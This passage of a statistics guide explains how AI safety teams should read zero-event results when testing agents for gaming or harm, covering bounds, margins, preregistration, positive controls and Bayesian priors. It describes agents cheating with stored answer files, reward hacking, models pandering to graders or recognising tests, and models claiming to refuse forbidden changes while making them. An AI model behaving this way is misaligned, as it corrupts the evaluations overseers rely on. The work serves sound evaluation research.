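Requiring every test to pass can also fail a model whose true rates are all low. If all ten true rates are 0.1% and the behaviours are independent, ten zero-event tests of 299 trials each will all pass only 5% of the time. Allowing one event in 473 trials per test raises this to 42%, and allowing two in 628 raises it to 77%. A team testing many behaviours therefore has more reason to allow an event or two per test.

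### Comparing two rates

Some studies look for a difference, perhaps between two models or between an agent with a safeguard and the same agent without it. If both groups have no events in 100 trials, the observed difference is zero, but the true rates could still differ. Newcombe's interval for a difference combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. If these limits run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the interval for p̂₁ − p̂₂ runs from

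(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √[(p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²]

to

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √[(u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²]

With two counts of 0 in 100, the observed rates and lower limits are all zero, and both upper limits are 3.7%. The interval for the difference between the groups therefore runs from −3.7 to 3.7 percentage points. To narrow it to one point either way, each group would need 381 trials with no events.

A baseline of zero also makes it impossible to show that a safeguard works, because the rate can't fall any further. On *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 14 hacks in 88 tasks to 0 in 89 under a stricter prompt, and Newcombe's interval for the reduction is 8.5 to 25.0 percentage points. The interval is approximate because it treats the two sets of runs as independent, although they used the same tasks. Before testing a safeguard, a team should check that the agent games the unprotected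 version often enough for a reduction to be detectable.

The control experiments in *Outcome Monitors* show why a comparison needs a margin as well as a power calculation. The study simulated each test 10,000 times for every candidate effect and found that the smallest effects it could detect with 80% power were 17 to 23 points. In one control, with no fault in the tools, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor. The smallest detectable effect there was 17 points, but the interval for the difference was only −5.3 to 5.3 points. The interval was narrow because only ten of the 114 pairs had different outcomes, five in each direction.

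If the study had registered an equivalence margin of 10 points, that interval would have supported a claim of equivalence. The interval for the comparison between a general warning and a specific one would not have supported it, because it ran from −11.4 to 6.1 points. The study registered no margin, so it was right not to claim equivalence for either comparison. The interval determines which effects a finished study can exclude, so a team needs to set the margin beforehand and compare the interval with it afterwards.

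### When the margin is too generous

A margin fixed in advance can still be so wide that almost anything passes. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examined GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments on people. A prediction passed if it was statistically equivalent to the human result within 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed 58 times, but with a margin this wide, those passes may be weak evidence that it can simulate how people respond.

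Shao and colleagues then tested a prediction of no effect for every experiment. That prediction passed on 42 of the 58 effects where GPT-4 had passed, because many of the human effects were close to zero. Over all 156 effects, it passed 72 times, more often than GPT-4. The better evidence for GPT-4 was the 16 effects where GPT-4 passed and the prediction of no effect failed, since a simulation with no response and the same noise would have produced fewer than two such cases.

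Narrowing the margin would not have solved the problem. With a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, the human results for 63% of the effects were too imprecise for any independent prediction to pass. The margin has to be narrow enough that a useless prediction fails and wide enough that a good one can pass with the available data.

A team planning a zero-count study can make a similar check by applying its rule to a model it already considers unacceptable. A floor of 10% requires only 29 clean trials, but the average exploit rate on *Reward Hacking Benchmark* before its defences was already lower, at 6.5%. A model with that rate would produce 29 clean trials 14% of the time. The team would then be correct to claim that the rate is below 10%, but the claim would be of little use.

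Researchers should also justify a margin in units that readers can judge. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, required models to have equivalent average toxicity before comparing their most toxic outputs. The margin was 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, which Zhou translates as a change in the probability of toxicity from 0.3% to 0.33%. Halving or doubling the margins did not change the study's conclusion.

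### A minimum number of eligible trials

The plan should set a minimum number of eligible trials along with the floor. Without that minimum, the invented team could register a plan of 299 runs, find that the agent had a chance to cheat in only 18 of them, and still announce a pass. For a 1% floor on the rate among eligible trials, the minimum is 299 with a judge that catches every event, or 373 with one that catches 80% of them.

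The number of eligible runs varies by chance, so a study sized to reach the minimum only on average will often fall short. If 30% of runs are eligible, 1,244 runs have about an even chance of including the required 373 eligible runs. Increasing the total to about 1,315 runs raises that chance to 90%.

Zhou used thresholds of this kind in a study of how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer as they get higher. Only scores above a high cut-off provide information about that, so Zhou required at least 500 such scores per condition, and a difference of at least 0.10 in the tail index, the number that describes the shape of the tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change the index by 0.28. But the pilot had only 100 scores above the cut-off in each condition, and with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard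 test of how well the statistical model fitted the data.

But the minimum of 500 is probably too low to support a null result. Zhou's formula requires 1,570 scores for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.10, and 500 scores provide that power only for differences of about 0.18 or more. The full study also used a stricter rule for declaring a difference than the formula assumes. With 1,570 scores, that rule would detect a true difference of 0.10 about 46% of the time and reach 80% power at about 0.15. A null under this rule is therefore reasonable evidence against a difference of 0.15 but weak evidence against a difference of 0.10, the registered floor.

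### What to register

To preregister a study is to record its plan, with a date, before collecting the data. For the invented team, a zero-event plan could look like this:

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent submits work that uses the stored answers, whether or not the checker accepts it |
| Unit | One run of one task, with a new task for every run |
| Effect floor | 1% of eligible runs |
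| Interval | One-sided 95% exact bound, divided by a judge sensitivity of 80% |
| Minimum eligible runs | 373, with eligibility decided without reference to the judge's flags |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 1,315 runs, and look at no flags before then |
| Exclusions | Exclude only runs that fail before the agent starts, and count later crashes as possible events |
| Too few eligible runs | Report the count and its bound, but claim no pass |
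| One or more events | Report the rate and its interval, and add no runs to this study |

The last two rows are the easiest to forget. If a team hasn't planned for missing a threshold, it will be tempted to relax the threshold or add whatever runs would meet it. The team may extend the study to find more eligible runs, as long as the plan provides for this and nobody has seen the flags.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, shows how such a plan works when the data fall short. The study ran nine models on simulated office tasks and compared the database before and after each run to find damage, defined as unauthorised changes that could not be undone. To estimate how often a single test run would miss the damage on a task where a model sometimes causes it, Khurdi registered a minimum of 8 model-task pairs with damage, counting only models kept out of the study's development.

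Only 5 pairs turned up. A single run would have missed the damage 57.5% of the time on average, which Khurdi reports as a descriptive figure. The main estimate remained 80%, from 13 pairs in the development models, as the plan specified. Adding weaker models, which damage more tasks, could have raised the number of pairs to 8, but Khurdi declined because this would have met the wording of the threshold while defeating its purpose.

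The plan also set a threshold similar to a minimum number of eligible trials. For a separate question about models that claim to refuse a forbidden change but make it anyway, a model counted only if it completed the main task in at least 3 of 16 runs. A model below that threshold would count neither for nor against the finding. Khurdi also set the larger sample of 32 runs for certain models in advance, because adding runs only when an interval looks too wide would let the results influence data collection.

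Even this careful plan did not say how to calculate the "pooled" miss rate, which it required to be above 50%. Weighting each pair equally gives 57.5%, which meets the criterion, but weighting pairs by their number of damage events gives 49.4%, which does not. Khurdi reports both. The plan also required rerunning any combination of model and task with errors in more than 20% of runs, but Khurdi did not rerun the three that exceeded this limit. One of them was among the 5 pairs, and excluding it would have raised the miss rate to 62.5%.

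A null result can meet its registered minimum and still be uninformative if the minimum counts the wrong unit. Khurdi found no task on which a model caused damage in every run. It had registered a minimum of 8 damage events for that claim, because the claim would be trivially true of a model that never causes damage. The held-out models produced 42 events, but these came from the same 5 pairs, and 0 in 5 gives a one-sided upper bound of 45.1% on the share of damage-producing pairs that cause damage in every run. Khurdi reports this bound and limits the claim to the tasks tested. Bringing the bound below 10% would have taken 29 such pairs, however many events each produced.

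## Telling a structural null from an underpowered one

The 26.5% bound in the invented study depends on 12 of the 200 runs being eligible, which the team cannot establish from the original transcripts alone. A transcript shows what the agent did, but not whether it could have solved the task without the answer file, or could have used the file if it had tried. Five checks supply the missing evidence, and the team can use the results to decide whether to run more trials or rebuild the test.

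### Remove the exploit

The team first deletes the answer file and reruns the same 200 tasks. The agent can now pass only by doing the work, so its pass rate measures honest success. In a pass-or-fail test where the shortcut has no other advantage, the agent had a reason to cheat only on the tasks it now fails, which could be anywhere from none to all 200. If it passes 160 and fails 40, any eligible runs must be among those 40 tasks.

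One attempt per task is only a rough guide to which tasks the agent can solve. A task that it solves half the time is equally likely to be recorded as a pass or a failure, so the team should run the agent several times on each task.

This check can also expose a poor judge. If the agent had passed 160 tasks without the file but 185 with it, the increase would be too large to attribute to chance, and the judge would probably have missed some gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety testing, recommends that reports on reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. They should also state whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code.

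### Tell the agent to use the exploit

For the second check, the team restores the file, tells the agent where it is, and instructs it to submit the stored answers. Suppose the agent succeeds on 190 of the 200 tasks, including all 40 it could not solve honestly, so it had the skill to cheat on those 40. In the original runs, it found the file on only 12 of them, so the main obstacle was finding the file.

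If the agent had failed on most tasks, it would probably have been unable to cheat. The team would have to read the transcripts before concluding this, because the agent may have refused an instruction it could carry out. A looser instruction to pass using any flaw it can find also tests whether the agent can discover the file itself.

A model may never exploit an easy target in a test. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trains models against AI judges to see which weaknesses they learn to exploit. One run used a judge known to be exploitable and a model that had not received the seeding used in the main runs. The model produced only 5 responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 samples, about one in 15,000. The run recorded no exploitation event, defined as a rise of at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This zero is poor evidence of restraint, because the model hardly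 ever produced a response that could have exploited the judge.

Success under instruction shows that an agent can game a task, but not that it is inclined to. GPT-5's gaming rate on *ImpossibleBench* changed greatly with the instructions, although its abilities stayed the same. The team can use the 190 successes in the invented study to identify where gaming was possible, but not as evidence that the agent would choose it unprompted.

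### Keep eligibility separate from the outcome

The team has to decide which runs were eligible without using the judge's flags. If it inferred eligibility from gaming, a study with no gaming would have no eligible trials, and every null would be structural by definition. It is better to count every run in which the file's name appeared in any output the agent received than to count only those in which the agent opened the file. The narrower criterion discards runs in which the agent saw the file and left it alone, which are the best evidence of restraint.

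Naboulsi (2026) faced this problem in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which tested whether language models invent sources more often after post-training. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. The base version of one model, OLMo-2, gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version, so the base version had few chances to invent one.

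Dropping the answers without citations would not have solved this, because an honest model also declines to cite when it knows no source. Naboulsi kept those answers in the denominator and warned that the base models' low rates do not demonstrate restraint. The study also included something close to the second check, in prompts that asked for at least two citations. Given those prompts, the three original base models mostly stopped citing, and their estimated fabrication rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%. A reader who saw only the 0.8% could mistake this failure to follow instructions for honesty.

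### Run a positive control

The third check is whether the study would have recorded gaming if it had happened. The team runs a model known to game, or gives its own agent a prompt known to make it game, while keeping the tasks, judge and reporting threshold the same. If the study again finds no gaming, the test or the judge may be broken, and the original zero supports no conclusion.

The control needs enough runs to make a zero surprising. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gamed 13.9% of the time on *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, and at that rate 21 independent runs would have a 96% chance of containing at least one event. The control might need more runs on the invented team's test. If the control model also has an occasion to cheat in only 6% of runs, it needs 49 runs for a 95% chance of at least one event, even if it cheats at every opportunity. A control that shows no events in ten runs may therefore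 be an underpowered null itself.

R1-Zero also serves as a control for the rest of that benchmark. Its exploit rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V3's, a model from the same family, with an interval from 8.9 to 17.4 points. The test can therefore record gaming, so the near-zero results for the two Claude models were not due to an inability to detect it. Those results could still have come from tasks that were too easy for Claude, because a control model shows only that some model had occasion to cheat.

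Prompting the tested agent itself to game the task avoids this difficulty. One flagged run shows that this agent can exploit the task and that the judge can notice. But the prompt may change the agent's inclination to game the task, so the gaming rate under that prompt is not an estimate of the agent's ordinary rate.

Childs (2026), in an essay on grading AI research systems, proposes treating a null as "unknown" whenever the grader has failed its controls or lacks power. Childs had built a grader to measure whether a system's knowledge of one physical process helped it predict another. Its scores showed no transfer, and Childs believed this result for about two weeks. But the score for a given target was the same whether the knowledge came from a related process, an unrelated one or shuffled data, so the grader was measuring something about the target alone.

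Childs rebuilt the grader and tested it on two air pollutants that disperse according to the same law, having chosen the pair in advance because transfer between them had to exist. The rebuilt grader recovered about 98% of the achievable skill. This is one person's account of a private system, but a safety team can easily make a similar comparison by giving its judge transcripts from an agent known to game its task and from an honest agent, then checking whether the verdicts differ.

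### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators have an established form of this requirement. Suppose a trial finds that a new drug does as well as an existing one. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, perhaps because most patients would have recovered anyway. Under the international guideline ICH E10, published in the United States as FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), such a finding is evidence of the new drug's effectiveness only if the trial could have distinguished effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones.

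This property is called assay sensitivity. When the FDA announced a draft of the guideline, it described assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments when there is one. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, criticised the final guideline for being too vague about how to interpret assay sensitivity.

A thorough QT study, for example, tries to rule out that a drug lengthens the QT interval, a section of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, by more than 10 milliseconds. Longer intervals can lead to dangerous heart rhythms. The study usually includes moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the interval. If the researchers can't detect moxifloxacin's effect, they can't treat a null result for the new drug as evidence that it's safe.

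A positive control can also validate new equipment. According to FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), continuous recorders largely replaced older machines in these studies without formal validation, because they had performed well alongside a positive control. For new automated methods of reading the QT interval, regulators expect evidence that the method can detect effects near the threshold of concern, not only very large ones.

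A QT study measures an average, so its positive control should have a small effect. An AI study that counts gaming events can instead use a model that games often, provided each event is as hard to spot as those the team is worried about. The choice of model matters more than the choice of volunteers in a QT study, because two language models may differ greatly in their ability to find and use an exploit, while volunteers in the same trial have broadly similar hearts. A positive control therefore does not replace the first two checks.

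Panossian (2026) reports a null result without a positive control in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it*. Panossian asked two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, to turn psychological theories into programs, and tested whether the two models' programs would behave more alike if the theories were written as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. In the test of the first hypothesis, which changed one input at a time, the instructions reduced the distance between programs by 0.03 in one analysis and increased it by 0.04 in the other. The measure runs from −2 to 2, and the registered minimum for support was a reduction of 0.15.

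Panossian examined two measurement faults that could have caused this null. The score is a ratio, which becomes unreliable if its denominator is close to zero, but no denominator was too small. The programs might also have failed to respond to the inputs that the evaluator changed. The criterion required every theory's programs to respond, and 60 of 64 audits failed it. But one theory fell short in 51 audits and another in only 5, and no theory fell short in all 64, so a general lack of response could not explain the result.

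Panossian acknowledges that ruling out these two faults does not establish that the study could have detected a difference of 0.15, since it neither registered nor ran a positive control. One option would have been to give the evaluator pairs of programs built to differ by known amounts. That would have tested the measurement, but not whether any change of wording could alter the programs the models write.

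### Vary the conditions

For the fourth check, the team repeats the first two with tasks that range from trivial to impossible and a file that ranges from hidden to plainly visible. The team can also vary the incentive by letting the agent report failure without penalty in some runs and telling it in others that only a pass counts.

The results may lead in several directions:

- Some settings produce many eligible tasks. The team should move its trials there.
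- The agent can use the exploit only on tasks that it can also solve honestly. It then has no occasion to cheat in this setup.
- Gaming appears at some settings. The original zero reflected the conditions of the first study, and the team now has a rate to report for those settings.

Testing many settings also gives the team many chances to find an event. If one setting out of 20 produces gaming, the report should list all 20, because readers could otherwise take that setting's rate as typical.

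### Look for signs that the agent recognised the test

An agent with the means and a reason to cheat may still behave well because it has recognised that it is in a test. To check for this, the team can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about graders, planted files or evaluations, and compare runs with and without details that make the test look artificial. If the agent's behaviour changes with those details, a result from the artificial version is a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

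Naboulsi cites a 2026 experiment in which standard tests missed a problem that had appeared elsewhere. Qi and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on 80 environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. The model then misbehaved in settings far from those environments, and 27% of episodes contained reasoning that the researchers classed as pandering to the grader. Yet in their usual automated audit and many of their standard alignment tests, the model looked as well aligned overall as it had before the training. This shows that a model can reason about how it is being graded and still produce clean results on tests designed to find misconduct, though it doesn't prove that the model recognised the audits.

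An agent that recognizes a test might behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript, or cheat more because it treats the test as a game in which only the score counts. The first possibility is more worrying for a zero count.

Suppose the team completes the 373 eligible runs in its plan and all are clean. With a judge sensitivity of 80%, the upper bound is just below the 1% floor. If the agent wrote in 93 of those runs that the task looked like a test, excluding them leaves 280 runs and raises the upper bound to 1.3%, so the study no longer meets its floor. Even the 1.3% bound is valid only if the agent recognised the test only when it wrote so, and if the remaining runs were equally tempting. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no mention in the transcripts does not rule out recognition.

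### Reading the results together

The table combines the positive control with the count of eligible trials. It applies to a study with no flagged events.

| Positive control | Eligible trials | Upper bound on gaming among them | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Any number | Not meaningful | No conclusion | Repair the test or judge, then repeat the study |
| Passed | Enough | Below the effect floor | Informative null | Report the bound and the conditions it covers |
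| Passed | Some, but not enough | Above the effect floor | Underpowered null | Add eligible trials |
| Passed | Few or none | At or near 100% | Structural null, if a full sweep finds no sweet spot | Redesign the test |

If the agent showed signs of recognising the test, each row's conclusion holds only for conditions the agent would also recognise as a test.

The invented team's positive control passes, but the team has only 12 eligible runs and a bound of 26.5%, so its null is underpowered. If the team ran more of the same tasks, with only 6% of runs eligible, it would need about 6,200 runs to expect 373 eligible ones. It could reach that number with fewer runs by writing more tasks like the 40 that the agent could not solve and putting the answer file in the agent's starting folder. If 90% of those runs were eligible, about 415 would be enough on average. The bound would then apply to hard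 tasks with a visible file, so the team would have to describe those tasks in its report.

If the agent had solved all 200 tasks honestly, there would be no eligible runs, and adding similar tasks would not help. One or two eligible runs would lead to almost the same decision. Those runs might only reflect errors in measuring honest success, and at a rate of 2 in 200 the team would need about 37,000 runs to get enough eligible ones. The team should redesign the test in either case, but it should not call the null structural until it has tried the other settings.

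Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for questions about obscure but real works. The first analysis did not find this, but it had only 73% power for the registered effect because the study had used 12 of its planned 23 models. Naboulsi called the null uninformative and added three more of the planned models, under a rule fixed before they produced any answers. This raised the power to 83%, and the analysis still did not find the predicted pattern. The new estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.93 and an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. The larger sample made the null more informative, although power was still only 69% at the stricter threshold that corrects for multiple tests.

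Other parts of the study supported no conclusion. Naboulsi found that the AI judge's verdicts had shifted during the study, and repeated one analysis separately for each of three periods. In the middle period, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by an estimated 9.1, with an interval from below a thousandth to above a billion. That estimate is not statistically significant, but it is not evidence that the effect had vanished. In the first period, where the statistical model could estimate the effect reliably, the odds ratio was 8.6, with an interval from 7.2 to 10.3. Naboulsi declined to treat results the model could not reliably estimate as nulls.

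Naboulsi had planned to count "misgrounded" citations, which name a real work but misstate what it supports. The rate was zero because the same judge never used that label. Testing the judge on citations known to be misgrounded, as a positive control, would have shown whether it could recognise them and might have explained the zero.

### Rescuing a failed hypothesis

A sceptic may object that a structural explanation can rescue any hypothesis. A researcher who expects an agent to cheat but finds no cheating can keep the hypothesis by saying that the test gave the agent no opportunity to cheat, and can repeat this after every zero count.

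The explanation is acceptable only if it also predicts where the behaviour should appear. Before running the redesigned test, the invented team could predict in writing that the agent will cheat in at least 10% of runs where it cannot solve the task and can see the file. If the agent cheated in none of 373 such runs, the prediction would have failed, and the team could not attribute the result to a lack of opportunities to cheat. The team should also decide in advance how many redesigns it will try.

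Even without a successful prediction, the first two checks can show that the original zero was uninformative. They do not show that the agent would have cheated given the chance. Naboulsi similarly argues that low power explains how a null can arise but is not evidence for the effect.

A structural explanation can also predict further failures. Kolluru and Sportsman argued that their graph of related skills could not improve a search tool because nearly all the graph's links came from the similarity measure the tool already used. If so, replacing some search results with neighbours from the graph should make performance worse, and it did. With six candidates allowed, search alone found the right skill for 74.4% of queries, while search combined with the graph found it for 63.2%. The graph also offered no path to the right skill for 73% of the queries that search had missed.

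This is good evidence for their account, although it concerns where the graph fails. A further test would draw the links from a different source, such as records of which skills people use together. If the account is right, those links could reach skills that the search tool misses. Kolluru and Sportsman leave this for later work.

### When a missing sweet spot is a finding

After a completed sweep, a team can report "we found no occasion for gaming" as a result if the positive control passed and the settings included both extremes of difficulty, incentive and visibility. The team must also have measured how often the model succeeds honestly and how often it can cheat when instructed to, using the same tasks for both. Separate averages cannot show whether there was any one task where the model both needed to cheat and could.

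The absence of a sweet spot is a zero count and needs an upper bound. Suppose the team tests 20 different tasks at each of 20 settings and finds that none of the 400 is eligible. The one-sided exact bound on the average eligible share is 0.75%. If the agent games only in eligible trials, the same bound applies to its overall gaming rate on this mix of tasks. For any single setting, though, 20 tasks give a bound of 13.9%, so the sweep could have missed a narrow sweet spot. The sweep also provides no information about the gaming rate among eligible trials.

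The finding may not carry over to another model, even a closely related one. When Naboulsi's prompts asked for citations, fabrication fell in three base models but rose from 47.8% to 71.7% in a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B. The team should therefore repeat the sweep for each new version of its agent, and whenever the agent gets better tools, starting with the settings where the previous version came closest to both needing to cheat and being able to.

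## How far a zero count should change beliefs

After 200 clean runs, the invented team can say with 95% confidence that its agent games fewer than 1.49% of runs, which is the exact one-sided bound. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many studies, not the chance that this agent is safe. Suppose one team has seen ten earlier versions of its agent cheat, and another has never seen an agent cheat. If each then recorded 200 clean runs, both would get the same bound, but the first team would have more reason to suspect its agent.

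A probability for a particular agent depends on what the team believed beforehand and on how strongly the data favour one rate over another.

### Comparing two rates

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the rate is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of an unacceptable rate by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate.

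Kaur applies this to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. For an unacceptable rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, the likelihood ratio after n clean trials is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no harmful outputs on 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 43.5%, so the result is almost no evidence for the lower rate. If exactly one of the 520 outputs is harmful, one factor in the formula becomes p_u/p_s, which is 2 here, and the ratio is 1.54.

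The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of rates, always with 520 prompts, even prior odds, and an acceptable rate half the unacceptable rate.

| Rates compared | Ratio, no harms | Probability of the higher rate, no harms | Ratio, one harm | Probability of the higher rate, one harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 21% | 0.54 | 35% |
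| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 37% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1.54 | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 1.95 | 66% |

Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker below that. At 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. But at 1% a single harm also favours the safer hypothesis, because that rate would produce about five harms in 520 prompts. A single harm is evidence of danger, yet weaker evidence than a clean result, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

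A single failure is much more informative about whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. If a procedure gives a false positive with probability ε, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, while a clean result barely changes the odds when the behaviour is rare. Kaur warns against comparing 1/ε with the ratios in the table, because they concern different questions.

The acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A larger gap between the rates would make a clean result more informative, but even with the largest possible gap, where the alternative to 0.1% is zero, 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.59.

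### How many trials a given change in belief requires

To reduce the ratio to a chosen threshold τ, the team needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]

clean trials. With p_s at half of p_u, a tenfold change in the odds takes 458 trials for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. The 299 clean trials that put a one-sided 95% bound below 1% change the odds between 1% and 0.5% by a factor of only 4.5.

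The threshold τ can be based on how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur sets τ at 1/(L × prior odds). A regulator who starts with even odds and sets L at 100 needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%.

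Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to rule out 0.1%. The suites' power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. These figures depend only on the suites' sizes and on assumed harm rates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. One suite measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

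### Procedures that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Stronger evidence can also come from a procedure that better separates unsafe models from safe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from a safe one. These replace p_u and p_s in the formula. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%.

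A campaign's failure is evidence that a model is safe only if the campaign succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If it succeeded against 90% of both, its failure would give a likelihood ratio of 1 and no evidence. A positive control can supply an estimate of q₁, the success rate against unsafe models, but q₀, the rate against safe models, is harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be safe. When trials are counted, a sequence of 100 prompts is one trial if the tester chose each prompt based on the previous reply.

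By the same reasoning, only eligible runs should change beliefs. Suppose an unsafe agent games 10% of eligible runs and a safe one games 1%. If all 200 clean runs were eligible, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe would be about 5 in a billion. With 12 eligible runs it is 0.32, and with none it is exactly 1, because both agents would certainly produce a zero.

Kaur's calculations assume independent trials with a constant rate and a fixed scoring rule. They also compare only two exact rates, although the true rate could take any value. If the tested model recognises the test and behaves better as a result, a q₁ measured on a control model that doesn't recognise it will be too high, and the zero count will look like stronger evidence than it is.

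### Probabilities from a zero count

To assign probabilities to all possible rates, the team needs a prior distribution, which describes its beliefs before it sees the data. With a Beta(a, b) prior, n clean runs give a Beta(a, b + n) posterior.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^(n + 1). The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. Statisticians call both "noninformative", but they lead to different conclusions from the team's 200 clean runs:

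| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the posterior | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| 95% upper limit | 1.48% | 0.95% |
| Probability that the rate is below 1% | 86.7% | 95.5% |
| Probability that the next 200 runs are clean | 50% | 71% |

With a 1% floor and a required probability of 95%, the agent passes under the Jeffreys prior but fails under the uniform prior, so the team should choose its prior before seeing the data.

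Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). Their 2009 paper, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that, of the common noninformative priors, only the uniform (Bayes–Laplace) prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. They recommend the uniform prior among the noninformative ones. They also correct a misuse of the rule by people who took 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in a future sample. Under the uniform prior, after a large sample with no events, a second sample of the same size has about a 6% chance of containing more than three events, so the 95% limit is 4.

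Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reject both choices. Each prior gives a 50% probability to rates above 50%, which few people would believe about a rare medical reaction or a cheating AI agent. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on what is already known. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old one caused them in 0.15% of patients. Their prior has a mean of 0.15% and gives a 95% probability to risks below 0.75%. Combined with the data, it gives an upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

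That example also shows how an informative prior can go wrong. The average risk falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, a sevenfold drop, although a true risk of 0.15% would produce 167 clean patients 78% of the time. The drop is this large because the fitted prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts more than half of its probability on risks below one in 500 million. Nobody in the example expressed that belief; it resulted from fitting a standard curve to an average and one percentile. A team that uses an informative prior should therefore check what it implies about very low rates.

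Winkler and colleagues also object to using an upper bound as if it were an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound, which seems cautious, as the test's false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using the mean of their posterior gives 5.3%. An AI team would make the same mistake if it used an upper bound on its judge's false-alarm rate to decide whether a flag was real.

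In a letter to the journal, Browne replied that an investigator unwilling to choose a prior will still want an upper confidence limit. That is a good reason to always report the exact bound. A team can then add results from the uniform prior and an informative one to show how much the results depend on the prior.

### Giving weight to "this cannot occur"

None of these priors lets a general law, such as "the model never games", become probable. Under a uniform prior on the number of gaming events in a million possible runs, 100 clean runs leave only a 0.01% probability that all million are clean. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts that Jeffreys responded to this kind of objection by reserving some prior probability for the cases where an event always or never happens. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) gives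 the resulting formula when those two cases get equal weight.

For a zero count, a simpler version is enough. Let w be the prior probability that gaming cannot occur in this setup, and spread the remaining 1 − w uniformly over all rates. If gaming cannot occur, n clean runs are certain. Under the uniform part, they have a probability of 1/(n + 1), the average of (1 − p)^n over all rates. The posterior probability that gaming cannot occur is then

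w / [w + (1 − w)/(n + 1)]

With even odds, 100 clean runs raise this probability from 50% to 99%. Most of the increase comes from ruling out high rates, which the uniform prior had treated as likely. If the team already believed that any gaming would be rare, the same data would count for much less:

| If gaming can occur, its rate is | "Cannot occur" after 100 clean runs | "Cannot occur" after 1,000 clean runs |
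|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1% | 61.3% | 90.9% |
| Exactly 0.1% | 52.5% | 73.1% |

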